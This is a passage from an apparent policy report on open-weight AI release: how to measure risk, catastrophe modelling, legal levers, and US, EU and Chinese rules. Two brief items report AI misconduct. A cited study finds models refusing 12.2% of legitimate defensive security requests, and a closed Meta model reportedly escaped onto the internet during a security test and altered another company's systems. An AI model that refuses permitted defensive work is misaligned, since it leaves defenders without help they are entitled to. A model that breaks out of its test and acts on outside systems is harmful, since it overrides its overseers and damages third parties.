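| Time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route | Record the dates of comparable releases, thefts and distillation campaigns; have a test team try to distil the model |
| Time and cost for different defenders to obtain a substitute and use it legally | Follow a sample of hospitals, banks and utilities from their first request to approved use |
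| Time from access to working, installed protection | Require early recipients to log when they find, patch and close each flaw |
| Number of attackers whom only easy public access enables, and the harm they would do | Give novices the same task with and without a packaged model; compare attack reports before and after a release |
| Extra defensive work from wider participation, and the relative cost of attack and protection | Compare fixes in projects that got access early and late; price finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws |
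| How often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an override takes, and whether sensitive records can stay inside the organisation | Send real defensive requests to each service, time the override in a drill, and trace where the records go |

The third quantity is probably the easiest to measure, since a company can make record-keeping a condition of early access. Results will differ between sectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that critical sectors have difficulty adopting AI tools because there are no standard quality checks for them, a problem attackers don't face. The first and fourth quantities are the hardest to measure, because attackers don't report their progress.

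Researchers have begun work on two of the others. *BountyBench* (2025) compares how well AI agents find, exploit and patch flaws in the same systems, and values their work by the rewards that companies pay for finding and fixing those flaws. Its agents completed patching jobs worth $14,793.50 and detection jobs worth $5,825. Those agents are now old, and the rewards don't include the cost of installing a patch everywhere.

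For the sixth quantity, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a competition. The models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases, and in 43.8% of those about making a system more secure. Requests that said the user had permission fared worse than those that didn't. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may have changed, but anyone can repeat the method with current models. The study did not measure how long an override takes.

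### Catastrophic losses

Commey's equations include a catastrophe in the one-time cost I as an expected loss, its probability multiplied by its size. With the starting values, I is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights. If it rose to about 0.73, controlled access would score as well as safeguarded open weights. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an extra loss of 350 units would raise it that much. For comparison, all four policies have totals between −1 and −2. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-thousand chance of an engineered pandemic from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, so for the worst dangers the analyst's guess would determine the ranking.

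A government can avoid this by setting a limit in advance. The red zone in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is one such limit, but developers who discover the danger only after publishing a model have to rely on measures in the wider ecosystem. Such a limit is most useful for biology, where a vaccine may take months to develop or never be developed. But it doesn't account for what defenders lose, and it prevents little if an equally dangerous model is already public.

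Closed models can also contribute to a catastrophe, for example if someone steals one or if many services that depend on the same model fail together. Commey's starting values set this contribution to zero, which favours controlled access. When Commey varied it, controlled access came out best in 25.8% of the settings in the lowest quarter of its range and 12.7% of those in the highest quarter.

### Events that affect everyone at once

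Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Releasing an open-weight model like GLM-5.3 breaks this assumption because both groups can download it on the same day.

If the two groups search independently at the starting rates, there is a 30% chance that after one year the sophisticated attackers have a substitute and the defenders don't. That chance falls to 11% if each group's average wait stays the same but the defenders can get a substitute only from a foreign release that reaches both groups at once, while the attackers also have a small chance of stealing or distilling a model. Because harm in the equations grows faster than the gap between the groups, assuming independence makes controlled access look worse than it should. However, defenders often need longer to put new weights to use, which would widen the gap again.

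A shared event also makes the result of defender-first access less predictable. The 55% in the first example is an average. If attackers get a substitute after one month, only about 19% of the selected defenders will have deployed their protection by then, compared with about 65% if attackers find none for the full five months. A government should plan for the one-month case as well as the average, because every organisation that hasn't finished deploying becomes exposed on the same day.

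### Attackers who learn from defenders

Commey's equations leave out the clues that a published patch gives attackers. If those clues cut the attackers' average wait from 13 months to five, the chance of success in the example would fall from 55% to 44%. Organisations without early access would suffer more, because the patch reveals the flaw while their systems still have it.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of learning in a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker can find the flaw independently or work it out from the patch. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview together, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale, and the defender was hardly better off. When the defender had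 Mythos Preview and the attacker still had Opus 4.6, the frequency was 0.26.

This objection therefore doesn't defeat the case for giving defenders early access, at least in theory. The calculated best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, or 168 days. But Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker stays one generation behind for the whole period, and GLM-5.3's weights were public after 143 days. The success rates in the game are also estimates, which GPT-5.1 produced by playing a panel of five experts.

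Evidence from real software suggests that learning from patches is a serious problem. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) started from public repairs to Linux, on which Android phones are built, and turned some of them into working attacks, typically in less than a day, using AI models that anyone can buy access to. Where they could trace the same repairs to Google's Pixel phones, the repairs took a median of 181 days to arrive. For devices like these, a defender-first period that ends when the patch is published ends about six months too early.

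## Choosing laws and policies that still work once weights are public

A government needs a law or an agreement to make a developer delay or cancel a release. Most such laws bind whoever controls a particular thing, such as a shipment of chips, a customer's account or a server. Publishing the weights ends the developer's control over the model, but other people still control the chips, accounts and servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can therefore still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Other laws can also still work under the same condition.

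### Six points at which a law can act

| Lever | Whom it binds | Does it reach a foreign developer? | What remains after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | Chip makers, exporters, cloud companies | Indirectly, by limiting its hardware | It slows the next model |
| Distillation from closed models | Customers of the closed model | Partly, through account bans and sanctions | It slows the next model |
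| The decision to publish | Developers within the country | No | Almost nothing |
| Hosting and distribution | Hosting sites, cloud companies | Indirectly, by limiting where people can get or run its model | Copies are harder to find and run |
| Commercial use | Companies and agencies that use models | Indirectly, by taking away customers | Full effect on people who obey the law |
| Liability | Developers and firms that build products on models | Only if it has assets or a representative in the country | Victims can still sue |

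The United States relies heavily on controls on AI chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department issued a rule in November 2026 to close a loophole in them. Chip controls can slow a Chinese developer that would ignore an American ban on publishing weights, but they may also encourage it to publish. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Chinese start-ups short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models. If they publish the weights, customers can run the models on their own machines. Start-ups also publish to attract investors and staff, so the chip shortage may be a minor reason.

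A developer that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models, but the rule never took effect.

Closed developers can ban customers who use distillation to copy their models, but the September advisory described how Chinese companies disguised their requests. The Trump administration has also considered putting Chinese open-model developers on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* predicts that this would cut off American access to their technology. That is probably overstated, because the list restricts what people may send to a listed company, and downloading a file sends the company nothing. A listing would still make American suppliers wary of the company.

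A licence or a compulsory test is the most direct control on the decision to publish weights, but it binds only developers within the country, and only until they publish. American export rules mostly exclude software and information that is already public. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including some made abroad with American chips. It exempted open weights (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). The Trump administration then chose not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

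Applying export controls to open models would in effect close them. An article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check who their users were, so they could no longer offer the file for anyone to download.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should test open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. Critics reply that nobody can enforce a ban on a published file. MacCarthy answers that people would have to get a dangerous model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service like Amazon's, and that American law can regulate both kinds of service.

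Such a ban would work well for ordinary businesses, and probably for most opportunists if the model is as large as GLM-5.3, but poorly against a gang that has saved a copy or for a model that fits on a laptop. MacCarthy compares it to gun control, but every gun has to be made and delivered, while one saved file can be copied for everybody. People could also turn to foreign hosts such as Alibaba's model library, ModelScope, and MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach offshore services.

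**Commercial use.** A government can regulate how people use a model without restricting the weights. Procurement bans do this, as does compulsory DNA screening, which applies whichever model a customer has used. Rules on use can affect a lot of activity. According to American Action Forum, open models, some of them Chinese, handle about 25% of the AI work at the telecoms company AT&T, which expects the share to reach 80%. Criminals will ignore such rules unless somebody else, such as a DNA supplier, has to enforce them.

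The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the defects. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can usually sue its importer or representative. This gives firms a reason to test a downloaded model before selling anything based on it.

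Liability works less well against misuse. The directive compensates only individuals, so a bank robbed by hackers who used a model could not claim under it. Under any law, the bank would have to identify the model and show that its release caused the loss. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls and says policymakers should focus on the firms that provide access to models. Those firms still have some control after a model is published.

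### How American policy came to exempt open weights

President Biden ordered a study of open weights in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported in July 2024 that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule out ever needing them. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on marginal risk and be ready to act if the risks grew.

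The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open weights more actively. It left developers to choose between open and closed release, and described leading American open models as strategically valuable because they might become global standards.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to develop classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. Under the resulting voluntary programme, the government can test a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. On 4 August the White House told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the administration wanted American open-source AI to be the world's first choice, and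 that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities qualify for testing, which probably means those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, an exempt model might face review later if its abilities jumped. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so outsiders can't check the details.

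The exemption is hard to reconcile with the NTIA's reasoning. The NTIA advised against restrictions on the understanding that the government would gather evidence. The 2026 policy follows the advice against restrictions but gives up one of the best chances to gather evidence, which is just before release, when a bad result could still change the decision to publish the weights. CAISI tests open-weight models, but its published assessments of Chinese models have mostly come after the weights were public.

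MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test it less thoroughly because of that. The exemption may make little difference in this case, since Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit even its closed models. It may also have excluded few dangerous models in August, when the best American open-weight models were well behind the closed ones. The exemption will matter more if the open-weight models catch up, as the administration wants.

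Even this administration's support for open weights has limits. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security omits them. But the administration still prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the administration announced a further executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and that the vice president praised this approach.

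### The export order that Commerce reversed

The restriction that the Commerce Department reversed in the summer of 2026 applied to two closed models. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that it involved a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards.

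Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June. Moon (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, reports that Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. The reversal therefore did not lift restrictions on any open-weight models.

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the servers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) dates the release of Kimi K3's weights to 27 July. A similar order to Moonshot after that date could not have switched off any downloaded copies.

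The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. If the department has this power, it could use that power against any company that serves a model to foreigners, including a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model, but not against someone running a private copy.

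### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of others, but they must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

They lose this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. The American rule of January 2025 set its threshold ten times higher and exempted open weights even above it. Both thresholds are only a rough measure of danger, because a developer that trains efficiently or distils another model can get the same abilities with less computing.

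The EU's rules cover any developer that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese developers. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some Chinese developers may not qualify for the open-source exemption, because some newer Chinese licences make large users negotiate separate terms, and the Commission's guidelines exclude such licences.

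The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Once a model is published, such an order can remove the developer's own copy and perhaps copies on cooperative hosting sites, but no others. The Act's requirements to test models and reduce risks therefore have most of their effect before release.

China regulates AI services offered to its own public more tightly than the publication of weights. Its main rule on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and Webster sees the same balance in the speech in which Xi Jinping praised open source. Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but did not, and Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

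Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown. The best models need expensive hardware, and the authorities already monitor the platforms needed to reach a large audience. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely cause. Webster wrote this 11 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out and about two months before Beijing announced its draft export controls. If those controls become law, they will govern whether the developers that matter most here can publish weights, which no American law can do.

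### Who wants what, and why

A group of companies led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter on 24 July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Kimi K3 had just appeared, and the press was reporting that officials might limit the use of Chinese models. The letter had 77 early signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and more than 250 in a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

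The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let organisations keep control of their data, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They admit that a developer can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for no "premature restrictions". They also want legal remedies against unlawful copying to be narrow enough to leave ordinary distillation alone.

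Many of them profit from openness. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Hugging Face hosts model files. DoorDash, which House committees were questioning about Chinese models, also signed. More than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance that month to build support for continued access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). In December, a software trade group made a similar appeal to lawmakers (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

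OpenAI signed the letter, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported on 22 July that the company was warning policymakers about powerful open weights. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. OpenAI sells closed models and also publishes gpt-oss, so it has commercial interests on both sides.

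Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. Anthropic wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Amodei worries most about biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus that would take years to defend against.

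All these measures would also help Anthropic's business. They would hold back its Chinese competitors, and a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, has warned that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which big firms use safety rules to keep out rivals. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but doubts that restrictions would stop sophisticated attackers. Anthropic does take some risk by supporting a power to block deployments, since the government had blocked two of Anthropic's models six weeks earlier.

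Some researchers would keep the weights of the most dangerous models closed. The Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that developers should not publish certain highly capable models, at least at first, if the risks outweighed the benefits. The red zone in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a later version of this idea. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations look for a path between fully open and fully closed. They argue that safeguards, new standards and preparing society could make open release safer.

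Civil-liberties objections focus on the power to license publication. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish some encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, which people write and read, because nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning.

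Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. When officials license films, American courts have long required a short deadline, a quick court decision, and a burden of proof on the censor. A licence for weights could include the same protections. The June order against Anthropic would have been a poor model because it stated no specific reason.

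### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Whether withholding an American model denies attackers anything depends on what they can already get. The signatories believe openness helps defenders, while Amodei expects the opposite in biology and says pre-release tests should settle the question. Nobody has measured how many would-be attackers would give up if hosting sites and cloud companies blocked a model. American Action Forum is right that evidence of the added risk is limited, although much of the evidence that open-weight models can write exploits appeared after the July letter.

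Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the evidence. American Action Forum cites an estimate that moving from closed to open models could have saved users $24.8 billion in 2025. Suppose everyone agreed that a particular release would save that much but add a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that killed a million people, which is an expected toll of 100 deaths. One person might accept that, as societies accept deaths from cars, while another might say a company has no right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. People also differ in how much they fear a few companies or a government controlling the best models.

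The dispute over the burden of proof is about values, though people often argue as if it were about facts. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants compulsory tests before release. The choice matters more for open weights, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after the first serious harm but can't withdraw weights that are already public. But a developer can never prove that a model is harmless, so a strict rule could block useful releases indefinitely.

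### A publication threshold and GLM-5.3

If Congress had passed a law in March 2026 barring American developers from publishing the weights of any model that scored above 50% on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known flaws, it would have covered Mythos Preview, which was announced in April and scored 57.2%. The law would not have bound Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August. Japan's AI Safety Institute later scored that model at 52.1%.

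The law delays attackers who rely on open weights from the date an American developer would have published a model above the threshold until a comparable foreign model becomes public. If the foreign model comes out first, the law doesn't delay them.

| American developer ready to publish | Delay for attackers |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 143 days |
| 1 July | 58 days |
| 1 December | None |

The first delay would have been valuable if defenders had used it to install patches. But the best American open-weight models trail the best Chinese ones by about three months, so a Chinese developer would usually have published a model that reached the threshold before an American one did. The law would then prevent little harm, and companies that wanted to run a model this capable on their own machines would have to use a Chinese one. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight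 development would leave companies worldwide in the same position. The law would matter more if a company with a leading closed model decided to publish its weights.

Congress could try to repair the law in several ways:

- **Extend it to hosts and cloud companies.** This would make GLM-5.3 harder for American opportunists to run. It would also take the model away from defenders.
- **Let the threshold rise with the best public model.** American developers would no longer have to withhold what anyone can download from China. But Chinese developers would in effect set the American limit, and each small rise would add to the total risk.
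- **Agree on it with China.** Such an agreement could bind the leading developers on both sides. MacCarthy thinks it feasible for narrow technical dangers and wanted to raise it in talks that were due to start in September. Each country would have to trust the other's tests.

Any version also needs a precise test. CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at about 61% on ExploitBench, counting the best of three attempts, so with a threshold of 55% the model would have failed under CAISI's method and passed under the Japanese institute's. The law would have to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools, require testers to remove the model's refusals before testing, and let someone other than the developer check the logs.

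A threshold is more promising for biology, because a delay could help more where defences take years to build. No public test has shown that an open-weight model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, so F may still be far off. It may also be closer than anyone knows, since CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biological questions were correct. Before passing such a law, a government should run the proposed test on the strongest open-weight models already available. If one of them exceeds the threshold, the law will come too late to keep that ability from attackers, and the government will have to rely on controls on DNA and other materials.
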